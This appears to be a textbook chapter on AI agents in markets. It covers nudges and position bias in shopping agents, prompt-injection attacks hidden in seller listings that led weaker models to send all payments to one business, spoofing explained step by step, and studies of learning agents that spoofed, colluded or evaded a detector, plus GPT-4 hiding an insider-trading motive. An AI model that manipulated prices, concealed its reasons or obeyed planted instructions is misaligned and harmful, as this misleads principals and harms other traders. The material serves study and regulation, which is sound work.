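A test can expose a false claim before anyone has bought, unlike ratings or guarantees that a seller backs with money. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a marketplace built around this idea, where sellers offer language models they have already trained to write in a particular style. A buyer who wants a similar style can save on training by starting from one of these models. A seller might be tempted to claim that its model writes in whatever style is most popular.

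Sellers upload the model itself and state its style as a list of numbers. The platform then runs the model on prompts that the seller hasn't seen and measures the style of what it writes. Buyers see the average of the claimed and measured styles, and the seller's pay for each sale depends on how well the two agree. In the default settings,

payment = price × (1 + 0.6 × score), where score = 2 × claim × measurement − claim²

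In a simplified case, style is a single number, the test measures 0.5 and the price is 100 dollars. A seller who honestly claims 0.5 scores 0.25 and receives 115 dollars, while one who claims 0.9 scores 0.09 and receives 105.40 dollars. The score falls by the square of the exaggeration, here 0.4² = 0.16, so a small error loses the seller far less money than a big lie. A floor on the score limits how much a seller can lose to an unlucky measurement.

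Exaggeration can still be profitable if it brings in enough customers. Suppose each sale costs the seller 15 dollars. Ten sales at the honest payment earn 1,000 dollars. The exaggerator makes 90.40 dollars on each sale, so it takes at least 12 sales to come out ahead. Shen and colleagues prove that honesty is a seller's best response exactly when the profit from extra customers is no larger than the loss from the lower score. They also assume that sellers don't coordinate with one another or train their models to do well on the test.

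In a simulated market with 50 sellers, 40% of whom exaggerated, buyers who relied on unchecked claims got 85.5% of the benefit they would have had with perfect information. Testing alone raised this to 93.6%, and linking pay to the test result raised it to 96.3%, so most of the improvement came from testing. In an experiment with real models, the marketplace reduced the training that buyers needed by 8.5% compared with unchecked claims (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 15.9%).

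Testing by the platform works for a model that the seller hands over, because the platform tests the same file that the buyer receives. A reseller of model access can choose a different model for every request. If it recognises a test question, it can send it to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. To catch this, a buyer's agent would have to mix in test questions that the reseller can't tell apart from ordinary work, and keep doing so long after the first clean result.

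## Steering the other side's agent

Suppose Karl repairs the seat and describes the chair accurately. He can still get more for it than it would fetch on its merits, by influencing how Ruth's agent chooses. He might pay for the top spot on the page, send his offer before other sellers do, or mention that 10,000 people have bought the same model.

### Manipulation, persuasion and lying

Manipulation means changing another agent's choice by something other than a better offer or true, relevant information. Traders can also manipulate a market price, which raises different problems. Karl persuades Ruth's agent when he points out that the chair fits under her desk. He lies if he says this knowing that it doesn't fit. He manipulates the agent without lying if he exploits its habit of picking whichever chair comes first in a list.

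Shops have long steered their customers' choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call the design of the setting in which people choose "choice architecture". As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) recounts, a nudge is any part of that setting that shifts behaviour without removing options or changing incentives, such as a pre-ticked box. Some nudges help the chooser, such as automatic enrolment in a workplace pension. A nudge becomes exploitative when its designer gains at the chooser's expense.

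Some cues are hard to classify. If 10,000 people really did buy the chair, that is some evidence that it is decent, so an agent should give the sales figure a little weight. An agent that pays 20 dollars extra because of that figure is probably giving it too much. Telling the difference requires measuring how much the cue changes the agent's choice.

### Putting a price on a cue

The basic test is to offer an agent two products with the same price, quality and fit, add a cue to one, and count how often the agent picks it. That count doesn't measure how much the buyer could lose, because the buyer does equally well with either product.

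Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore raised the price of the product with the cue until the agent chose it only half the time. They call the premium at that point the cue's price-equivalent. They used matched pairs of headphones and coffee machines, balanced the order in which the products appeared, and ran 113,472 trials. The table gives some of the headphone results as a percentage of the price. Jev is the cheap model from the ride-hailing experiment.

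| Cue added to one product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular choice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Top best-seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Only a few left | 1.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "9 out of 10 keep it" against "1 out of 10 returns it" | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

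With the 10,000-customer claim, a seller can charge about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones and GPT-4o will still buy the more expensive pair half the time, so its user loses about $8.40 per purchase on average. Without a cue, GPT-4o almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products, even when the price gap was only 10%.

This calculation assumes that the cue is worth nothing to the buyer, which is debatable for popularity, since a best-seller may be better in ways its rating doesn't capture. GPT-4o's behavior in the last row of the table is much harder to defend, because both sentences state the same fact and it would pay 22% more for the cheerful version. GPT-4o did give less weight to an endorsement from experts in an unrelated field. A recommendation from audio experts was worth about 20% on headphones and only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

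A price-equivalent also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products with cues even when they cost more than twice as much, but it also picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%. The figures for strong cues shifted by up to 8 percentage points when the researchers reworded the task, so the ranking of cues is more reliable than the exact percentages.

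The principal's loss is harder to measure when products differ. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that earlier studies of sponsorship bias in shopping agents don't treat a model's choice of product as a measure of its user's gain. It also describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a chatbot that actively promoted sponsored e-books made people much more likely to choose them. When offered a dollar in place of the book, these people were not significantly less likely to keep the book than people who had used an ordinary search page. The chatbot changed what people chose, but it isn't clear that this left them worse off.

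### Position, badges and wording

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They randomized positions, badges, prices and ratings to isolate their effects on the agents' choices.

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 chose most often from the first column, Claude from the middle two and Gemini from the right-hand side. Claude chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, where it chose it 4.5% of the time. An "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered the same 10% chance to 8% or 9%.

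Allouah and colleagues fitted a formula to these choices, which puts a price on each cue. It scores each product as

score = *b* (if it has the badge) − *a* × ln(price) + other terms

so the badge makes up for multiplying the price by *e*^(*b*/*a*). For Claude Sonnet 4, *b* is 1.060 and *a* is 1.623, which gives 1.92. A product with the badge could cost 92% more and do just as well. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment was designed to change prices only moderately, and an agent has some reason to trust a platform's endorsement.

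Sellers can also tune their product descriptions. An AI model rewrote the description of one product in each category, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, although three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone case with Gemini as the buyer. Bringing out relevant facts is persuasion, and we can't tell from the sales figures how much of the gain came from it.

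Telling the agents to ignore a product's position barely reduced the effect. The effect also persisted when the agents received the products as a plain data list, which is how they are likely to shop through the new commerce protocols.

### Do newer models still follow cues?

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. They rebuilt an online grocery shop that had been used in an experiment on people. Each of 3,600 agents bought six items, choosing between two products for each. Some agents found one product already selected, and others saw one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product got the nudge, so agents that ignored it would pick that product half the time.

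| Nudge | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents slightly less likely to accept the default and slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction label. Following the label may have been reasonable. The agents had no instructions about taste and only a picture and a short description to go on, so a satisfaction rating was useful evidence. The 86% is more worrying, because a ticked box is poor evidence of quality. But the nudged products weren't worse or more expensive, so these results don't show how much a user would lose when an agent follows a nudge. A price-equivalent test on the newest models would show that.

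### The first offer usually wins

When agents act on both sides, timing can matter more than anything on the page. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market that Microsoft released in October 2025. Customers' agents look for a restaurant or building contractor that meets all of a customer's requirements, such as particular dishes and outdoor seating. They question businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one. A customer's gain is

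utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal normally costs 20 dollars, a customer who pays 18 at a suitable restaurant gains 22, and one who pays 18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating she wanted loses 18. The researchers add up these gains to get consumer welfare. Their larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

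When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered welfare further for most models. With 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Models accepted the first of three proposals between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most cases they almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage for responding first, though in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, the advantage was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the leading models,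 whereas order did matter in Allouah and colleagues' shop.

A buyer's agent that takes the first offer may miss a better one. Suppose Karl's agent offers the chair at 65 dollars within a second, and another seller offers an equally good one at 55 a few seconds later. If Ruth's agent has already paid, she has spent 10 dollars more than she needed to, and Karl has learned that faster software earns him more than a lower price. Ruth's agent could avoid this by collecting offers for a fixed time before comparing them.

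### Fake awards and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards, invented customer reviews or made alarming claims about competitors. These are misrepresentations, so the test measures resistance to lies more than resistance to true but irrelevant cues.

Other businesses used hidden instructions, known as prompt injection. The attacker writes text in a listing or message that looks like an order from the agent's own principal or operator. A language model receives its real instructions and the listing as one stream of text, so it can mistake one for the other. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) distinguishes these attacks from nudges, which influence an agent as it carries out its task. A marketplace can ban hidden instructions outright because they have no honest purpose in a product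 listing, but it can't remove every nudge, since any list has to put some item first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them well, though the more forceful hidden instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Hidden instructions often led these three models to send all their payments to the manipulative business, and false awards and reviews worked especially well on the two small models.

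An agent that recognizes every false claim in a listing can still be easy to steer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions.

### When the platform and its sellers both learn

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error what earns them the most. The platform chooses how to rank products, which ones get a badge, and whether to display a decoy. The sellers choose how hard to optimise their product descriptions and how much to bid for a good position. Although they never communicate, Affonso calls the result collusion because their separate choices exploit the same weakness, and vertical because a platform and its sellers are not competitors.

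A formula stands in for the AI shopper. It scores each product as

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses for position, badges, wording and decoys

and picks products with higher scores more often. The consumer's real gain is quality minus price.

| Who learns | Consumer's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, honest descriptions) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
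| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects added up, the combined loss would be 27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4%. The actual loss is 19.7 percentage points larger. When the platform ranks sellers by quality, the better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions, so strong wording tends to accompany good products. When the platform ranks by payment, a poor seller can buy the top spot, where the wording has the most effect on the agent.

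In a further test with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' tactics helped consumers even when payment made up two-thirds of the ranking, but did them great harm when payment alone determined it. Affonso calls this a binary switch, but the test included no payment shares between two-thirds and 100%.

The simulation has no real language model in it, and the sellers can't change their prices, so it leaves out the most obvious way to compete. Its results also rest heavily on the size of the position bonus. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and costs 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and costs 0.32. On merit, the agent's formula puts the best one ahead by only

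0.15 × 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.17 ≈ 0.05

while first place adds 1.30. It is then no surprise that position bias alone accounts for most of the harm. Affonso based the bonus partly on Allouah and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time, and describes the other models as similar. But Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply only about 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

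The mechanism is plausible, and removing the agent's biases almost eliminated the extra harm. Consumers who overrode half of the agent's recommendations still lost 15.1%. Competition law offers little help because American and European rules against collusion require an agreement, and there is none here. Affonso suggests holding platforms liable for rankings that exploit agents, or requiring shopping agents to pass tests for resistance to bias.

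### Does competition remove these tactics?

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) why exposing dishonest sellers' tricks can fail to win customers for honest ones. Suppose a chair costs shops 50 dollars to supply, and they add a 20-dollar assembly fee that most buyers don't notice until late. Assembly costs the shop almost nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to 30, so most buyers pay 50 in total. A buyer who spots the fee and assembles the chair herself pays 30, less than the 50 an honest shop would have to charge to cover its costs.

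Now a rival advertises an honest price of 50 and warns everyone about the fee. The buyers it warns go to the other shops, where they pay only 30 because they know to avoid the fee. The warning costs the rival money and wins it no customers, so no shop gives one.

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue more broadly in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that if people have a weakness someone can profit from, competition ensures that someone will, much as shoppers quickly fill any short queue at a supermarket checkout.

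AI agents that avoid fees might even hurt people without one. If half of the chair buyers have such an agent, shops collect an average of only 10 dollars in fees per chair and have to advertise it at 40. Buyers with agents then pay 40, and everyone else pays 60 instead of 50.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this prediction in a simulated car rental market. Language models played 200 renters and six sellers, and half the renters received an AI assistant that could cancel a pre-selected extra. When the sellers' behaviour was held fixed, the assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day. When sellers could adapt, they raised their daily rates and the saving shrank to $8.70. Part of the remaining saving was unrelated to fees, because renters without an assistant sometimes failed to book a car and had to take taxis.

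Renters without assistants paid only about $0.40 more, which is indistinguishable from zero, although a forecast based on simple rules had predicted $3.60. Sellers raised their rates but also cut their fees, so renters without assistants paid fewer fees too. But these simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas fewer than 1% of real online shoppers open a licence agreement, so hidden fees may have worked less well in this market than they would in a real one.

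Whether competition removes a cue also depends on whether every seller can copy it. Suppose a best-seller claim lets one shop charge $113 for a chair that normally sells for $100. If its rivals can truthfully make the same claim, they will, and the agent will go back to comparing prices. The sellers will all have spent money on wording without gaining an advantage. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work on real search assistants in which recommendation rates fell for every product as more sellers planted text to attack their rivals.

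Only one seller can have the top spot, though. If it is worth 13 dollars a sale, sellers will bid nearly that much for it, so the platform gets the gain and the buyer still pays 113 dollars. A shared model makes this worse, because copies of one agent are all likely to favor the same position, at least until the next update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

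More accurate agents don't always get better prices, either. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026), two sellers each choose a markup and one of three ways to describe the same fees to an AI buyer. The buyer found the best offer 84% of the time with a calculator, but only 69% of the time when it received verified totals instead. Ning then worked out which prices profit-seeking sellers would choose against each buyer. The consumer's worst-case gain was 53 units with verified totals and 33 with the calculator. One possible reason is that a few mistakes at high prices are worth more to sellers than many mistakes at low ones. The result is fragile, because resampling the scenarios gave differences ranging from 13 units in the calculator's favour to 34 in favour of verified totals.

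Even an honest shortlist can lead a buyer to a poor choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models consumers who give too much weight to whichever of price and quality stands out. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two chairs. The better one is worth 100 dollars to her and costs 60, while the basic one is worth 40 and costs 30. Quality stands out because the chairs differ proportionally more in quality than in price, so she buys the better chair and gains 40 dollars.

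An AI assistant then finds a third chair, worth 80 and priced at 45, and competition lowers the price of the best chair to 58. The assistant correctly shows Ruth the two best options, but they differ more in price (29%) than in quality (25%), so price now stands out to her. If she counts quality at only 60% of its worth to her, the best chair seems to gain her 60 − 58 = 2 and the middle one 48 − 45 = 3. She buys the middle one and gains 35, which is 5 less than before, even though the chair she used to buy is now cheaper. An agent that chose for her would avoid this mistake, but Guo and colleagues find that sellers may then raise their prices, because an agent gives full weight to the quality differences between their products.

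### Does misleading an agent mislead its consumer?

Lawmakers wrote consumer law with human readers in mind. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to her choice. The test in the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) is whether a practice deceives the average consumer and is likely to make her take a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken. Neither text mentions software that chooses for a consumer.

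In the easiest case, the seller makes a false claim and Ruth's agent repeats it to her before she approves the purchase. The seller has misled Ruth herself, and it shouldn't matter that the claim reached her through software. The FTC has long pursued manufacturers that supply false claims for retailers to pass on.

The outcome is less clear if the agent buys within a limit Ruth set in advance and she never sees the claim. The seller could argue that it misled no human. Ruth could answer that the agent is her tool, so deceiving it changed her purchase. The tribunal in *Moffatt* reasoned similarly about Air Canada's chatbot, but that case concerned the seller's software.

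The deception tests are a poor fit for hidden instructions, which a human reader may never see, and for cues that steer an agent without saying anything false. Rules on unfairness suit both better. In the United States, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Ruth can hardly avoid a bias she doesn't know her agent has, and under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The European directive also forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' decisions, even if they contain no false statement.

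Since 2022, the directive has also required sites that answer a consumer's search to disclose clearly when a seller has paid for a higher place in the results. It doesn't specify whether a search by an agent counts as a search by the consumer. The disclosure would probably have some effect on an agent that received it, since all three models in Allouah and colleagues' experiment penalized products labelled "Sponsored".

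A regulator would also have to prove that the cue changed what people bought. This may be easier with agents than with people, because an investigator can run the same agent with and without the cue, as Buecheler and colleagues did. But the investigator would need the version of the model that made the purchases, and the provider may have replaced it by then.

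## Manipulating prices, and the problem of intent

A trader who distorts a market price affects everyone who trades at that price, including people who never dealt with the trader, whereas a listing that steers Ruth's agent makes only Ruth overpay. Most research on such manipulation covers stock and futures exchanges, where software has traded for decades and manipulation is illegal. Liability often depends on what the trader intended, which is hard to establish when the trader is a program that learned its own strategy.

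### How traders move prices

Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, distinguish three kinds of manipulation:

- Action-based manipulation changes what an asset is worth, or appears to be worth. In 1901, managers of the American Steel and Wire Company bet against their own firm's shares and then closed its mills. The price fell from about 60 dollars to about 40. The managers collected on their bets and reopened the mills, and the price recovered.
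- Information-based manipulation spreads false news. In August 2000, Mark Jakob sent out a fake press release saying that the chief executive of Emulex, a network equipment maker, had resigned. The shares quickly lost more than half their value, and Jakob, who had bet on a fall, made about $240,000.
- Trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling. In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the trading firm Athena Capital Research $1 million. On most days for six months, Athena's algorithm had flooded the last two seconds of trading with orders to push closing prices in its favour.

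The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 banned American managers from betting against their own firms and banned spreading false information about firms, as Allen and Gale recount. Trade-based manipulation, which relies only on buying and selling, is harder to ban because each trade looks like any other. Allen and Gale showed that a trader who has no private information can still profit from it if investors think the trader might have some. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it back down, so the trader would otherwise tend to buy high and sell low. But investors who see the buying suspect that good news is coming and keep the price up long enough for the trader to sell.

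Trade-based manipulation can also work if an order's effect on the price grows more slowly than its size. Suppose an order for 100 shares moves the price by 10 cents, an order for 900 moves it by only 30 cents, and each order trades at the price it leaves behind. Starting from $10, a trader makes nine purchases of 100 shares, which cost $10.50 a share on average and leave the price at $10.90. Selling all 900 at once lowers the price to $10.60, so the trader gains 10 cents a share, or $90. If the effect were proportional to size, the sale would push the price back to $10 and the trader would lose $450. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, cite a large body of evidence that the immediate effect of real trades on the price does grow more slowly than their size.

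Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, would reserve the term for schemes that both make prices less accurate and make the market less liquid, so that it costs more to trade quickly. An investor who buys because of her own research is not manipulating the price under this definition. Others may become warier of trading with her, but her buying moves the price closer to the share's true value. Jakob's press release did both kinds of harm, since it pushed the price away from the true value and gave everyone a reason to trade more cautiously. Kyle and Viswanathan also require that the trader intend the scheme. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* quotes their explanation that a legal scheme and an illegal one may involve identical behaviour and differ only in the trader's private intent.

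### Spoofing, step by step

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists unfilled offers to buy and sell. Spoofing means misleading people who read the book by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 shares to sell. The best offer from a buyer is $20.00, and the book shows 2,000 shares wanted and 2,000 for sale near that price. The agent adds orders to buy 10,000 shares a few cents lower, where nobody is likely to accept them. Other traders now see six times as many shares wanted as offered. They expect the price to rise, so they raise their own offers to $20.05. The agent sells its 1,000 shares to them and cancels its buy orders. It gains

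1,000 × (20.05 − 20.00) = 50 dollars

and the buyers are 50 dollars worse off once the price drifts back to $20.00.

A spoof order is a real commitment while it stands, unlike a false claim about a rival buyer. If someone sells the agent those 10,000 shares and the price then falls by 20 cents, the agent loses 2,000 dollars, as much as it gains from 40 successful rounds.

A rise of 5 cents is also a generous assumption. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, measured how imbalances in the order book predicted the prices of five Nasdaq stocks on one day in 2012. They estimated that, for Microsoft, an imbalance like the one above went with a rise of about a sixth of a cent over the next second, or less than $2 on 1,000 shares. The link was close to zero relative to the gap between buying and selling prices for the three stocks where that gap was widest. Small gains can still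 add up. A California day trader who pleaded guilty to a spoofing scheme in June 2026 had made $1.3 million, according to Price (2026), in *California Trader Admits To $1.3M Securities Spoofing Scheme*.

### Why it only fools traders who read the book

Spoofing works only on traders who treat other people's orders as information. A buyer who has worked out that a share is worth $20.00 and never looks at the order book won't pay $20.05 because of fake orders.

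In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman built this difference into a simulated market. "Zero intelligence" traders set their prices from their own estimates of value and ignore the book. "Heuristic belief learning" traders use the book to estimate how likely an order at each price is to succeed, and set their prices based on that. Fake buy orders make these traders expect higher prices, so they offer more.

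Traders who ignored the order book would be immune to spoofing, but they would lose useful information, since most orders are genuine. In a longer version of the study, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) found that learning from the book made prices more accurate and raised the total gains from trade. Some traders therefore kept learning from it in equilibrium, which left the market vulnerable to simple spoofing that distorted prices and reduced those gains. An exchange can reduce the damage by hiding part of the book, but that also deprives honest traders of information.

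In simulations by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm in a market with many standing orders. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) reviews research that found real spoofers more active in busy periods. The two findings are compatible because trading can be busy while few orders are waiting in the book.

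### Software that learned to manipulate

Wang and Wellman programmed their trading agent to spoof. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) asked whether software would learn to spoof if trained only to make a profit. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The reward was trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange.

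The simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders with private estimates of the share's value and 10 fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. Byrd trained a detector on examples from a spoofing program he had written himself. It scores a series of orders from 0 (innocent) to 1 (spoofing). This table shows average results per simulated day:

| Trader | Its profit ($) | Order-book traders' profit ($) | Detector score |
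|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 517 | −1,654 | 0.000 |
| Learner that can't cancel orders | 405 | −1,776 | 0.000 |
| Learner that can cancel orders | 61,764 | −756,587 | 0.755 |
| Same learner, steered away from actions the detector flags | 21,871 | −83,964 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted learner learned to spoof without being told to. With smaller fake orders than those in the table, it made as much as $120,997 a day. The ordinary traders gained slightly, presumably because the fast traders had been profiting from them and no longer could.

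Byrd concludes that the learner in the last row made a good profit without spoofing. But it earned about 40 times as much as the honest strategy, and the order-book traders lost about 50 times as much to the market as they did with an honest trader present. Some of the learner's profit may well have come from manipulation that the detector didn't recognise, which Byrd acknowledges this kind of guidance can't prevent.

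The market also made spoofing easy for the learner to discover. Byrd gave it only a few actions, which included placing buy orders just below the market price and cancelling them, and the fast traders were easy to fool. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had gone further by giving its learner ready-made manipulative actions, so it only had to learn when to use them.

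Tsaknaki and colleagues let their learner buy or sell any amount up to a limit at each of 21 steps, rather than choose from a menu, as long as it started and ended with no shares. When prices were moderately volatile, it found profitable manipulation and did better than a conventional program that knew the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate the numbers in it. When prices were very volatile, neither method could find the opportunity. However, manipulation was the only way to make money on average, because prices otherwise moved at random and the learner could not end with shares.

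Price manipulation isn't always profitable. *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation* (2026) recreated a 2008 laboratory market with simulated traders of different temperaments. The manipulating program made no profit in either the simulation or the original experiment.

### Language models as traders

The experiment in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and hid its reason dates from 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced that model. Nandi and colleagues tested much newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, though on different behaviour. The models traded in 1,680 simulated 12-minute sessions, making a decision every minute. They were told either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker, which earns money by offering to buy and sell at the same time. In many sessions, orders in the book moved the price, so spoofing could have been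 profitable.

Neither model triggered a spoofing alert. The only alerts were for trades in which a model's new order matched its own earlier one. Traders sometimes do this on purpose to inflate trading volume, which is called wash trading. Here it looks more like carelessness, since the models gained nothing from it. When no control blocked such orders, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, but in 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

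The models had only twelve decisions in which to discover a strategy, and they were given ordinary tasks with their reasoning switched off. A model under strong pressure to make money might behave differently. The study also doesn't show whether these models would act on an insider tip.

Nandi and colleagues then asked Sonnet to design trading schedules that would profit from fake orders and evade the alerts. It refused in all 240 rounds. But a simple random search found schedules that evaded the rules by splitting one large order into several smaller ones, so a person who wants a spoofing program doesn't need a language model's help.

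Language models may matter more as victims of manipulation than as manipulators. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes how one fabricated post could move a market if many trading agents run on similar models. The agents would all respond to the post by placing genuine orders on the same side, which would move the price and inflate trading volume without any spoofing. The attacker wouldn't need to own any of the agents. The paper's simulation left out the agents' own effect on prices, so it didn't test this market-wide prediction.

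### Crypto and prediction markets

The best-documented crypto cases involve people who used ordinary bots. In October 2024, US prosecutors charged 18 people and firms with fraud and manipulation after the FBI created a token called NexFundAI as bait. Firms had offered to use bots to fake trading in such tokens. The bots did what their owners designed them to do, so intent wasn't hard to identify.

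The same month, Truth Terminal, a language-model account on the social network X, began promoting a token called GOAT that somebody else had created. The token's market value passed a billion dollars within weeks. The account's wallet held some of the tokens, so it stood to gain from its own posts. The case shows how an agent could raise the price of a token it holds by promoting it, though holding a token and praising it isn't manipulation by itself. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) describes a related problem with tokens tied to AI investment agents, where people mistake a rise in the token's price for good trading by the agent.

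Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained agents on hourly crypto prices and gave some of them a reward designed to make them manipulate prices. The manipulative agents produced fewer periods of market stress than agents that followed the crowd, but those periods lasted longer. Since Zheng chose the reward, this doesn't show that agents would learn to manipulate prices on their own.

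In prediction markets, people trade contracts whose price serves as an estimate of how likely an event is. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made trades that moved the price at random in 817 real markets. The effect faded over time and was weaker in markets with more traders, but some of it remained 60 days later. An AI agent could easily make such trades in hundreds of markets at once.

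### Manipulation is not collusion

A single trader can manipulate a market, but collusion takes at least two, who hold back from competing with each other. Collusion doesn't require a false signal, because every price and order can be genuine.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products. The agents soon charged customers more than competition would allow, although nobody had told them to cooperate and none of them had misled customers. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went, and the researchers traced part of this effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

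Traders can collude by buying less than they would if they competed. Suppose two traders learn that a share priced at $10 is really worth $13. Each share they buy raises the price by 1 cent, and both pay the final price for all their shares. If they compete, each buys 100 shares, the price reaches $12 and each gains $100. If both stop at 75 shares, the price reaches only $11.50 and each gains 75 × $1.50 = $112.50. The people who sell to them get 50 cents less per share, and the price stays further from the true value.

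Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning programs end up holding back in this way without communicating. When there is little random trading in the market, the programs learn to punish one another. If the price moves too far, which suggests that somebody has traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while and everyone's profit falls. When there is a lot of random trading, they hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. A program drops an aggressive strategy after one unlucky result and never learns that it was good. At levels of random trading between these two, the programs don't collude, according to Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*.

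Agents can also collude to manipulate prices. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, programs that can plan ahead respond to good news by buying together until the price is above the true value. Trend-following traders then buy too, and the programs sell to them. Again, the setup included no instruction to do this.

Goldstein argues that such simulations are quite credible because software, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory. This doesn't address two other objections: real markets may have fewer predictable trend-followers than the simulated one, and the traders in the collusion study all ran the same algorithm with the same settings.

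### Whose intent counts

Under American law on futures and other derivatives, an order counts as spoofing if the trader places it intending to cancel it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces this rule, has said that reckless trading isn't enough. Byrd notes that a program that learned to spoof by accident might therefore not break the rule. For shares, the main fraud rule requires scienter, a guilty state of mind.

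The intent requirement protects honest traders. Market makers cancel most of their orders because prices keep changing, so cancelling orders is weak evidence of spoofing. In 2015, a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal spoofing case after the programmer who had written his software testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work like decoys. If software learns a strategy by itself, there may be no such request for a witness to describe.

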